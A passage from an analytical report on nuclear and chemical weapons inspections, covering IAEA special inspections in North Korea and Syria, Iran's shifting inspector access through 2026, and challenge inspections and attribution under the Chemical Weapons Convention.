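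Talks with the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal on 11 June 1993, just before it would have taken effect, but the dispute over access continued. In a letter that September, which the United Nations circulated, North Korea's atomic energy minister told Blix not to "unilaterally insist on our acceptance of inspection only" and called the whole issue political. By 1994 the government was claiming a "unique" status under the treaty. In a statement circulated by the United Nations (1994), it maintained that inspectors were there only to check that no material had gone missing since February 1993, which would have barred them from investigating the years in dispute.

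In the spring of 1994 North Korea destroyed much of the remaining evidence. It shut down the reactor in April and began to unload about 8,000 fuel rods in May. The agency wanted to measure a few hundred rods from known positions, because fuel at the centre of a core undergoes more irradiation than fuel at the edge. Comparing each rod's irradiation with its position would have shown whether the core dated from 1986, as North Korea claimed, or from 1989. North Korea instead offered samples from the storage pond, where the rods' original positions could no longer be identified. The agency refused because such measurements would be meaningless. North Korea unloaded the rods much faster than it had said it would, and on 2 June Blix reported that the agency's ability to establish what had happened was "seriously eroded".

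The other available penalties were weak or dangerous. On 10 June the Board suspended technical aid worth about $250,000 a year. North Korea left the IAEA in response, though the treaty still required it to accept inspections. The United States sought UN sanctions, but China and Japan opposed its first proposals, and many people feared that sanctions could lead to war. Former US president Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang and restarted negotiations. Albright (2001), in *Weapons of Mass Destruction and North Korea*, recalls that most people thought the United States could not force North Korea to comply without going to war.

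### The Agreed Framework

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for two modern power reactors and, until these were ready, 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. It did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its past nuclear activities, the issue that had started the crisis, until much of the reactor project was complete and key nuclear components were about to arrive.

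Negotiators expected this to take about five years, but construction was slow. At the event in 2000 where Albright spoke, Jon Wolfsthal of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimated that the components might not arrive until 2007. Meanwhile, the agency monitored the freeze. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agency was confident the five frozen facilities had stopped work. But North Korea would not let the agency apply safeguards to the reprocessing plant's liquid waste tanks, which might have held some of the evidence about earlier campaigns.

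The deal collapsed before the deadline for access arrived. In January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It restarted the reactor, reprocessed the fuel it had unloaded in 1994 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. But the freeze had kept that fuel in storage under the agency's watch for more than eight years. Albright estimated that the fuel held about 25 kilograms of plutonium, give or take eight. Although the deal showed that a government could refuse a special inspection and be rewarded with reactors, it was reasonable to give up immediate access to old waste in exchange for control of the fuel.

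It remains uncertain whether North Korea emptied the reactor in 1989. Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025), in *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, simulated both histories and found that the isotopes in reprocessing waste could distinguish between them. Inspectors would need samples of the waste, which the agency asked for in 1993. The simulations produced estimates of the reactor's total plutonium production by 2018 of about 79 kilograms in one case and 83 in the other. The difference matters much less now than in 1993, when it could have meant that North Korea had enough plutonium for a first bomb.

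North Korea's refusal strengthened the case for reform. Mayhew, in *Proactive or Reactive*, concludes that the episode reinforced a conviction member states had already formed after Iraq. It was also encouraging that the agency had caught a false declaration with ordinary safeguards rights and better laboratory work. Rosenthal and colleagues caution, however, that the suspect activities were at or next to declared facilities, which probably made them easier to expose.

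### Special inspections after North Korea

The special inspection in Romania had worked because the government wanted it. In South Africa, the government's cooperation made one unnecessary. South Africa joined the treaty in 1991 after secretly building nuclear weapons. As in North Korea, the agency had to check a first declaration that covered years without inspectors. South Africa let inspectors go wherever they asked. They investigated a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, hidden beneath a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance, and an abandoned facility outside the fence of a nuclear site. Their questions contributed to the government's decision in 1993 to disclose that it had built and dismantled six bombs. The government then invited the agency to verify this.

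The agency faced an unwilling government again in Syria. In 2007, Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour that turned out to be an undeclared reactor. The agency sought answers from Bashar al-Assad's government for years but did not demand a special inspection. One plausible reason is that a refusal would have sent the matter to the Security Council, which had been unable to get inspectors into the sites at Yongbyon in the North Korean case.

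The investigation moved forward when Syria's government changed. In 2024 inspectors took samples at three places linked to the reactor. At one, they found many particles of processed natural uranium. Some of these could have come from converting ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step towards making reactor fuel. Arms Control Today (2025) reports that the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, granted the agency unrestricted access after a meeting in June 2025. By August 2026 inspectors were excavating the bombed site, and Syria had declared newly discovered nuclear material, according to Arms Control Today's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026).

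The agency told its members on 1 September 2026 that the site had infrastructure "consistent with a nuclear reactor". Zappei (2026), in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, quotes its finding that Syria under Assad "failed to report nuclear material, facilities and activities". The agency now considered its outstanding questions resolved, as Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters. In *Syria*, Britain's statement to the Board that month, Farrey (2026) said the dispute was fifteen years old. The agency had the right to request a special inspection throughout that time, but it got answers only after a new government let it dig.

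## Iran, 2002–2026: access gained and lost

Since 2002 Iran has twice given IAEA inspectors much more access than its safeguards agreement required and later withdrawn it. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran also withheld access that the agreement requires.

Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974. Three later arrangements widened inspectors' access at different times. The oldest is the early reporting rule for new plants, which the Board approved in 1992. The Additional Protocol allows short-notice visits, known as complementary access, to places beyond the declared plants. Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six other countries added electronic monitoring and a deadline for disputes over suspected sites.

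| Period | What inspectors could do in Iran | What ended the period |
|---|---|---|
| To February 2003 | Inspect declared sites; learn of a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived | Exposure of Natanz |
| February–December 2003 | Receive early designs; visit suspected workshops if Iran agreed | Iran's bargain with the European Union |
| December 2003–February 2006 | Also make short-notice visits under the protocol, including to some military sites | Report to the Security Council |
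| February 2006–January 2016 | Mainly inspect declared sites; no early designs from March 2007 | Start of the 2015 deal |
| January 2016–February 2021 | Use the protocol again, receive early designs, visit Natanz daily and monitor electronically | Iranian law passed after US withdrawal from the deal |
| February 2021–June 2025 | Inspect declared sites and material | Israeli and US strikes |
| Late June–September 2025 | Very little, under a law suspending cooperation | Agreement in Cairo |
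| September 2025–February 2026 | Visit most undamaged sites with advance notice; no bombed sites | New war |
| From 28 February 2026 | Visit undamaged sites occasionally; only the Bushehr power plant between June and November | |

### Natanz and a workshop in Tehran

In August 2002 news media reported that Iran was building a large underground nuclear plant at Natanz. Intelligence agencies had found it, according to *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards* (2015), a history of the case by the London research group Vertic. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, asked Iran's vice-president about the reports that September. A visit planned for October was delayed until 21 and 22 February 2003, when ElBaradei saw a pilot enrichment plant with more than 100 of its roughly 1,000 centrifuge casings installed, and a commercial plant being built for more than 50,000 centrifuges.

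Iran accepted the early reporting rule on 26 February 2003, eleven years after the Board had called on states to adopt it. Days earlier, Iran had shown ElBaradei the Natanz plant, which the rule would have required it to report sooner. Because Iran had not yet accepted the rule when it began building Natanz in secret, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) did not list the construction as a breach. The breaches it did list mostly concerned 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds that Iran had imported in 1991 without reporting them, and the places where it had stored and processed them.

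Inspectors also wanted to see a workshop in Tehran belonging to the Kalaye Electric Company, which had made centrifuge parts. Iran said the work there had involved no nuclear material, which, if true, meant it had no duty to declare the building. Iran first refused the agency's request to visit and take swipe samples, arguing that such visits were compulsory only for states with an Additional Protocol in force. It then let inspectors see part of the workshop in March and all of it in May, and later allowed them to take samples, which showed traces of enriched uranium. By August, inspectors had found that Iran had altered the building, which may have affected the sampling results.

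Iran had told the agency that it developed its centrifuges through simulations and tests without uranium. When inspectors noticed that 1.9 kilograms of imported uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, was missing, Iranian officials blamed leaking valves. Iran later admitted that it had tested centrifuges with the gas.

### The protocol as a way to avoid the Security Council

The United States invaded Iraq four weeks after ElBaradei's visit to Natanz, and many people speculated that Iran might be next. In June 2003 the Board urged Iran to conclude an Additional Protocol "promptly and unconditionally". In October Iran promised the European Union that it would sign one and apply it voluntarily, hoping in return to avoid a finding of non-compliance and a report to the Security Council. Iran signed on 18 December.

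The protocol soon proved useful. In early 2004 inspectors used complementary access at several sites, including military ones, and found equipment for reprocessing. Between June and September they visited six locations connected with activities such as centrifuge testing, laser development and plutonium separation. Vertic notes, however, that the most startling news came from Iran itself, which admitted that it had deceived the agency about matters such as laser enrichment and a more advanced centrifuge. It is hard to separate the effects of access from those of Iran's admissions, because a government that expects inspectors to come and take samples has more reason to admit what it has done.

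The Board waited two years before finding Iran in non-compliance. Vertic argues that a prompt finding in 2003 might have strengthened the agency's credibility, but might also have prevented it from discovering much of what it later learned. Iran afterwards claimed that the delay weakened the case for a referral.

The bargain with the Europeans collapsed within a year of Iran's signature. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and decided in February 2006 to report it to the Security Council. Iran, which had accepted the protocol largely to avoid such a referral, stopped applying it that month. According to the UK Government, Iran also suspended early design reporting in March 2007.

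The UN Security Council then imposed sanctions. In 2010 the Council required Iran to apply the early reporting rule but only called on it to ratify the protocol, and Iran did neither.

### The 2015 deal and its 24-day procedure

Inspectors regained wider access through the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran concluded with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States on 14 July 2015. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Under the text, annexed to UN Security Council Resolution 2231, Iran committed to full early design reporting and agreed to apply the protocol provisionally and "subsequently seek ratification".

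Some of the new measures covered activities that Iraq had once not been required to disclose. Inspectors could monitor all uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and account for centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows for 20 years. For 15 years, they could also visit Natanz daily, measure enrichment continuously with instruments, and use seals that reported their status electronically. Iran agreed to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors. But Russia insisted on wording that these measures "should not be considered as setting precedents for any other state", so the deal gave inspectors no new powers in other countries.

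The deal also set a timetable for disputes over undeclared sites. The agency first had to tell Iran why it was concerned about a location and ask for an explanation. This exchange had no deadline. If Iran's answers did not settle the matter, the agency could request access, giving its reasons in writing. The timetable began with that request.

Suppose the agency made its request on 1 March. Iran could let inspectors in or propose another way to show that nothing undeclared was there. The two sides had 14 days, until 15 March, to agree on an arrangement. If they failed, the dispute went to a Joint Commission of the seven countries and the European Union. Its members had up to seven more days, until 22 March, to advise, by consensus or by at least five votes out of eight, on the "necessary means" of resolving the concern. Iran then had three days, until 25 March, to carry out the advice, for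 a total of 24 days.

Under the voting rule, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could together outvote Iran, Russia and China. When the United States left the deal, the other four Western members were one vote short.

Critics thought the procedure too weak. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* pointed out that the outline agreement of April 2015 had said Iran would "be required" to give access to suspicious sites, but the final text was very different. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) noted that the word "advise" left it uncertain how far the other powers could dictate what Iran must do. The text also did not clearly limit how long Iran and the agency could spend trying an agreed alternative to a visit. Even so, the procedure improved on special inspections because it set a timetable, which did not exist when North Korea refused a special inspection.

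Whether 24 days was too long depended on what Iran might be hiding. Uranium is hard to clean up completely, and inspectors later found particles at Iranian sites well over a decade after the work there had ended. Computers, or equipment for testing explosives without uranium, would be much easier to remove in time.

### Three undeclared locations

In May 2018 President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. The following year Iran began exceeding the enrichment limits but continued to apply the protocol.

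Inspectors therefore still had complementary access, and in 2019 and 2020 they used it at three undeclared locations, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. They found man-made uranium particles at all three. Rafael Grossi, who had become Director General in 2019, said in the June 2025 *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that over years of questions Iran had either not answered or had given answers that were not technically credible, and that it had tried to "sanitize" the sites. The agency concluded that the three sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It could not determine whether the nuclear material involved was still outside safeguards.

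The finding was about old work, and the agency did not report a current bomb programme. But the finding meant that Iran's declarations had been incomplete even during the years of greatest openness. Inspectors were also lucky to reach the three sites when they did, because they soon lost the right they had used to get access.

In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law to expand the nuclear programme and cut inspections unless the United States dropped its sanctions. Iran Watch's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* notes that the Biden administration refused. In a letter of 15 February 2021, which the IAEA (2021) quoted, Iran announced that it would stop several "voluntary transparency measures" on 23 February. These included the protocol, early design reporting, the deal's monitoring technology and the long-term presence of inspectors. Iran's envoy to the agency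 offered to resume all voluntary measures if sanctions were "effectively lifted", according to the Crisis Group.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) disagreed that early reporting of nuclear facility designs was voluntary. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, considered Iran's decision to stop it contrary to the safeguards agreement. The effects became clear in June 2025, when Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan without giving its exact location.

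That month the Board found Iran in non-compliance because of its lack of cooperation over the undeclared sites. Grossi had also warned members that Iran had accumulated more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors knew about this stockpile because they still had access to declared material.

### The strikes and the loss of ordinary access

Inspectors were due to visit the new Isfahan plant on the day in June 2025 when Israel began bombing Iran, but had to cancel. Over twelve days, Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. At the end of the month, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a new law. Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026).

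Iran still allowed some inspections. On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspections after the attacks. In November Grossi told the Board that Iran had since let inspectors into almost all the undamaged facilities, with advance notice (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors had not entered any of the bombed facilities, and Iran had not submitted the report it owed on the material there.

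On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and starting a war that continued into the autumn. Accounts differ on how much this war affected nuclear sites. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, says nuclear facilities were hit. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, from Reuters, mentions no major strikes on them since June 2025.

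In September Britain, France, Germany and the United States complained that inspectors had not entered any declared facility since June. In a joint statement, reproduced in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they called a report to the Security Council a mandatory step that the Board had postponed for more than a year to give Iran a chance to cooperate. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran. It was the first referral in twenty years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

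The referral had less force than the one in 2006, which led to sanctions. China and Russia, which can veto Security Council action, voted against the referral and argued, as Iran did, that it had no legal basis. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) therefore describes action as unlikely. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Later that month, President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Inspectors did visit the undamaged Bushehr power plant from 12 to 15 September.

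### The November 2026 Board meeting

When the Board met in November 2026, the agency had been unable to check Iran's most sensitive material for seventeen months. Liechtenstein (2026) reports in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* that the agency's guidelines call for a check every month. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent usual for weapons. At 60 per cent, that amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a possible bomb, so further enrichment could yield enough for about ten. The agency also did not know where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

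On 19 November the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling". They said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out of the bombed sites, and that the agency had long been ready to return. In September they had said that no circumstances could justify suspending the safeguards agreement.

Iran replied that American and Israeli attacks, and threats of more, had made normal inspection impossible. It said that the United States, as a Board member, would learn what inspectors found, and that there was no "solid guarantee" it would not use the information to choose targets. Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports Najafi's complaint that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect. Iran still said it was committed to resuming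 full safeguards when conditions allowed, and it had not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Concealment, withdrawal or force?

Iran's concealment explains why other states wanted more access, but is less helpful in explaining when access fell. Iran had hidden nuclear work for about twenty years before 2003, yet it gave inspectors considerably more access once others exposed that work. Still, its refusal of samples at Kalaye and its cleaning of the undeclared sites look like attempts to hide evidence. The 2021 halt also ended complementary access while the agency was still asking about those sites, which may have been a welcome side effect for Iran.

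The American withdrawal is the better explanation for the halt itself. Iran's law tied inspections to sanctions, and its envoy offered to restore them if the sanctions ended. But Iran waited almost three years after the withdrawal to act, and it also dropped early design reporting, which the agency regarded as compulsory. The withdrawal also can't explain why Iran had abandoned the protocol in 2006, when no such deal existed.

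The use of force is the most convincing explanation for the collapse of inspections in June 2025. Inspectors had a visit to Isfahan scheduled when the bombing began. When Iran later readmitted them, it let them into only the undamaged sites. Iran's stated fear about what happens to the information inspectors collect also fits Coe and Vaynman's theory. The location of its 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium would be extremely valuable to an air force planning another strike. But Iran would also conceal that location if it had decided to build a bomb, so its silence is consistent with either motive. The Western powers' point that inspectors could enter the sites safely does not address Iran's worry about what happens to the information afterwards.

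Fear of attack may have made Iran more willing to admit inspectors in 2003, when it could hope that opening its sites would keep the dispute out of the Security Council and make war less likely. In 2026 it was already at war, and nobody had assured it that admitting inspectors would stop the strikes.

### Why Iran could take the access back

A signed Additional Protocol enters into force only after the state completes its own legal steps, which in Iran include approval by parliament. Until then, the government can apply the protocol provisionally or voluntarily. Iran did so in both periods of wider access and never ratified the protocol. This gave inspectors access without waiting for a parliamentary vote that might have failed. But the government could stop applying the protocol by letter, and in 2021 it did so with eight days' notice.

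Iran could also use provisional access as a bargaining chip. It offered the protocol in 2003 to avoid a referral, accepted it again in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, and in 2021 promised to restore it if the relief resumed. Ratification would have weakened Iran's bargaining position, so the circumstances that persuaded it to open its sites also gave it a reason to keep access temporary.

Ratification would not have guaranteed access either. Iran's parliament suspended cooperation in 2025 even though the country's safeguards agreement had been in force for 51 years. Iran had also twice stopped early design reporting, despite the agency's view that Iran could not do so unilaterally. If Iran had ratified the protocol, ceasing to apply it in 2021 would have been a clear breach. The Board could have reported that breach to the Security Council, but Russia and China could still have blocked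 any penalty.

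## Chemical weapons: challenge inspection and the attacks in Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans governments from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Its strongest inspection power lets any party demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, supplies the inspectors. Because this power is part of the treaty itself, a party cannot drop it separately, whereas Iran was able to drop the Additional Protocol by letter. There is no public record of any government requesting a challenge inspection, even though Syria joined the convention in 2013, secretly kept some of its weapons and carried out further chemical attacks.

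### From "anytime, anywhere" to managed access

In April 1984 the US vice-president, George H. W. Bush, took a draft chemical weapons treaty to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. It provided for inspections of suspected sites at short notice with no right of refusal, an approach that became known as "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors for decades, and sceptics suspected that the United States had made the offer expecting it to refuse. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted the principle of mandatory challenge inspections. American officials then had to think seriously about admitting foreign inspectors to US weapons laboratories, intelligence sites and chemical companies.

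They were having the same second thoughts about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the two countries signed that December. American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile bases and factories in July 1988, the first such visits under an arms treaty between the two countries. Inspectors could give as little as 16 hours' notice and name the site only after they landed, but they had to choose it from a list in the treaty, so they could not search an unlisted warehouse for a hidden missile.

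A list of sites was a reasonable compromise for missiles, which need large factories and special vehicles, but it would have been much less useful for chemical weapons, because an ordinary-looking pesticide plant may be able to make the ingredients of a nerve agent. Negotiators in Geneva therefore kept the right of inspectors to go anywhere and argued about what they could do there. By 1991 the United States, with Britain, Australia and Japan, was proposing weaker rules letting a government offer alternatives to full access. British officials had rehearsed inspections at their own military sites and found that managed access protected most secrets. Negotiators included managed access in the text they completed in 1992.

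Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, and later the Gulf War, made the talks on a chemical weapons ban more urgent. But the idea of letting inspectors go anywhere predated the discoveries in Iraq, and it survived mainly because the Soviet Union unexpectedly accepted an American offer. Negotiators then spent five years limiting what inspectors could learn.

### The vote and the timetable

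Article IX of the convention, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives each party the right to have an inspection "conducted anywhere without delay". A party sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and to the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. The request must describe the suspected breach, include the party's evidence and give the site's coordinates, if possible to the nearest second (about 30 metres of latitude).

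The Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) decide that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. The accuser and the accused cannot take part. If both sit on the Council, 39 members remain, and the inspection goes ahead if just nine of them abstain or vote to allow it, so abstentions help the accuser. At the IAEA, by contrast, a disputed request for a special inspection becomes a demand only if the Board agrees.

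An annex to the convention, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable. The table gives the deadline for each step at a site the accused state has not declared.

| Hours from inspectors' arrival in the country | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 before | The Director-General tells the accused state which site the accuser has named |
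| 0 | Inspectors land and present their mandate |
| 12 after | The state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 after | The state accepts the boundary the accuser drew, or proposes a wider one |
| 36 after | The state brings inspectors to the boundary, and they start monitoring the exits |
| 108 after | The state lets inspectors in; if the two sides still disagree about the boundary, the state's version stands |
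| 192 after | Inspectors finish, having had up to 84 hours inside, unless the state agrees to more |

Access to declared sites is quicker. Inspectors must get to the boundary within 24 hours of landing and can usually enter within three hours of reaching it.

An accused government can take five days to let inspectors into an undeclared site after learning which site they want to see. For the first 24 hours, nobody has to record what leaves. For the next 24, the state can keep the records itself, using traffic logs, photographs or video. Once inspectors reach the boundary, they can film the exits, check departing lorries under managed access, and take air, soil and wipe samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the site. They may not search people who leave or their private cars. These rules would have given inspectors a record of the convoy that left the Iraqi camp at Falluja by the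 back gate in 1991, unless Iraq had sent it out on the first day.

Inside the site, the state must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches, and it may protect national security. Staff can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can insist that chemical analysis tests only for the presence or absence of chemicals on the treaty's lists and their breakdown products, so that inspectors can find out whether a plant has handled nerve agent without learning its commercial recipes. They can also limit inspectors to a sample of buildings, which the inspectors choose. If the state holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the withheld item is irrelevant to the accusation, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

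The inspectors then report the facts and how much the inspected state cooperated. The Council decides whether that state broke the treaty. It also considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, may make the accuser pay some of the cost.

### Why governments have not used it

Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, called the challenge mechanism the convention's most significant feature. One reason no government has used it is that less confrontational options exist. A party can ask another, directly or through the Council, to explain something suspicious and is entitled to an answer within ten days. Two governments can also arrange a visit between themselves. These options can clear up a misunderstanding, but a government determined to cheat can give a false answer within the deadline.

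The accuser also takes a considerable risk, because inspectors may find nothing even if the accusation is true. Suppose a government thinks it 80 per cent likely that a rival has hidden weapons at a site. If it is right, inspectors who arrive after the rival has spent several days cleaning up have an even chance of finding evidence. If they find none, the accuser should still think the weapons 67 per cent likely, by the formula used earlier for Iraq, but a neutral government that started at 50 per cent should think them only 33 per cent likely. The accuser has lost support and may have revealed how it found out about the site. The rival can then demand an inspection in return.

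Some accusations also don't involve a known site. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, had died from epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. They sent their findings to the OPCW, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Without knowing where the poison was made or stored, they would have had trouble naming a place to inspect.

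No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, probably because asking has become politically harder the longer the procedure has gone unused, as happened with the IAEA's special inspections. The first request would be a very grave accusation, even though the treaty provides for requests to clarify doubts. Supporters can argue that challenge inspection works by deterrence and so doesn't need to be used, but this explanation is less persuasive. Deterrence may have worked in countries that gave up their weapons or never made any, where it can't be observed, but it did not work in Syria.

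### Syria joins the convention

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. They killed an estimated 1,400 people, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility, and the United States threatened air strikes. Under pressure from both Washington and Moscow, Syria joined the convention to avoid the strikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. It acceded on 14 September.

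On 27 September the OPCW Council and the UN Security Council set out special rules for eliminating Syria's weapons. One rule allowed inspectors to visit any place that another party identified as part of the weapons programme, unless the Director-General considered the visit unwarranted. Other governments could therefore direct inspectors to suspected Syrian sites without requesting a challenge inspection.

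Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Ships took the chemicals out of the country in 2014, during a civil war, and other countries destroyed them. The OPCW has also verified the destruction of all 27 facilities, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The effort succeeded in removing a known arsenal. A crisis and a threat of force led a government that had stayed outside the treaty for two decades to give up most of its chemical weapons within about a year.

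The OPCW could confirm that Syria had destroyed what it declared, but not that the declaration was complete. From 2014 an OPCW team compared the declaration with samples, documents and interviews, and found gaps and contradictions. The team raised 26 issues and settled only seven. The other 19 concerned large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors could not verify.

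Chemical attacks also continued. Government forces used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and attackers used chlorine at Douma in April 2018. The United States bombed Syrian targets after each attack. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have demanded a challenge inspection after Douma instead of striking. An inspection would have been lawful and cheaper than strikes, and refusing it would have put Syria in clear breach of the convention. But inspectors already had special powers in Syria, and another legal right would not have made Assad's officials more honest about where they kept their chemical weapons. A challenge inspection would have required good intelligence about a particular site.

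### Naming the attackers

Inspectors also faced the question of who had carried out an attack, which the nuclear cases had not raised. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which began work in 2014, determined whether chemical weapons had been used but did not identify who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify the attackers. The investigators blamed the government for several attacks, including the one at Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State group for others. Russia, Assad's ally, vetoed the renewal of their mandate, and the investigation ended in November 2017.

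Western governments then took the matter to the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, where each member has one vote and none has a veto. On 27 June 2018, at a special session, the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have OPCW staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The proposal needed 71 votes to pass, two-thirds of those cast for or against.

Russia objected that the decision went beyond what the treaty allowed. It argued that the convention made the OPCW a technical body and that only the Security Council could assign blame, so the members were in effect amending the treaty without following the amendment procedure. China still takes a similar position. Xinhua's *China calls for early resolution of Syrian chemical weapons issue* (2026) reports a Chinese envoy's complaint that some of the OPCW's accountability bodies had exceeded their mandates.

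The objection has some basis. Under Article IX, inspectors determine facts and the Council decides whether a state has broken the treaty, and nothing in the convention expressly creates a team to name culprits. But the convention also lets the Conference take measures to ensure compliance, and its rules for investigating alleged use require inspectors to report any information that might help identify where the weapons came from. A finding that a particular air force dropped a gas cylinder is also factual, and it imposes no punishment. The majority's reading was therefore defensible, though a state that had just used its veto understandably felt that the others had gone around it.

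The new Investigation and Identification Team examines cases where the OPCW has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and that the earlier joint investigation did not report on. It names a perpetrator if it has "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than a criminal court would require. Its fifth report, published in January 2026, concerned an attack on Kafr Zeita almost ten years earlier. The team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder, which hit a cave system and injured 35 people. It began the investigation in March 2024, while Assad was still in power, and finished it with access to Syrian territory and records from the new government.

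The Conference gave this power to the OPCW for Syria only. For other countries, it allowed staff to offer technical help to governments that asked. OPCW experts have visited Ukraine three times and confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained CS, a riot-control agent that the convention bans as a method of warfare, but they have no standing mandate to determine who used it. In March 2026 the Director-General told the Council that a system for identifying perpetrators outside Syria would need a new decision by member states in each case. On allegations from Sudan's civil war, he said his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative", according to the OPCW statement.

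Naming the attacker gave other states grounds to penalise Syria. In July 2020, after the team's first report, the OPCW Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the doubts about its declaration. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights, according to the Oman Observer. Newsday notes that this was the first time the organisation had imposed this penalty on a member. Assad's government still kept its weapons, and the 19 issues remained open.

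### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and OPCW teams began visiting sites with the new government's help in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW now had information about more than 100 others. Some of the first evidence came from barrels buried at one site, where samples taken in August 2025 and January 2026 contained two chemical warfare agents or traces of them. The Syrian authorities also handed over 34 boxes of documents containing more than 50,000 pages, and former weapons scientists agreed to interviews.

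Inspections remained difficult even under a government that had invited inspectors in. In August 2025 scientists from the old programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW and the Syrian authorities postponed a visit because the area was unsafe, and the OPCW asked the authorities to leave the cylinders where they were. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said the next day that they had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a local scrapyard, where inspectors found parts that might have come from them. The government opened an investigation, but inspectors had lost the chance to examine possible chemical weapons intact.

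The US-Israeli war with Iran caused more delay. OPCW staff left Syria on 17 March 2026, after the war began, and returned once security improved. In early May, a team went to several undeclared sites near the northern coast and in central Syria. It found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* puts the number of munitions at more than 70 and says the teams also found ingredients for sarin. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council on 4 June that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013.

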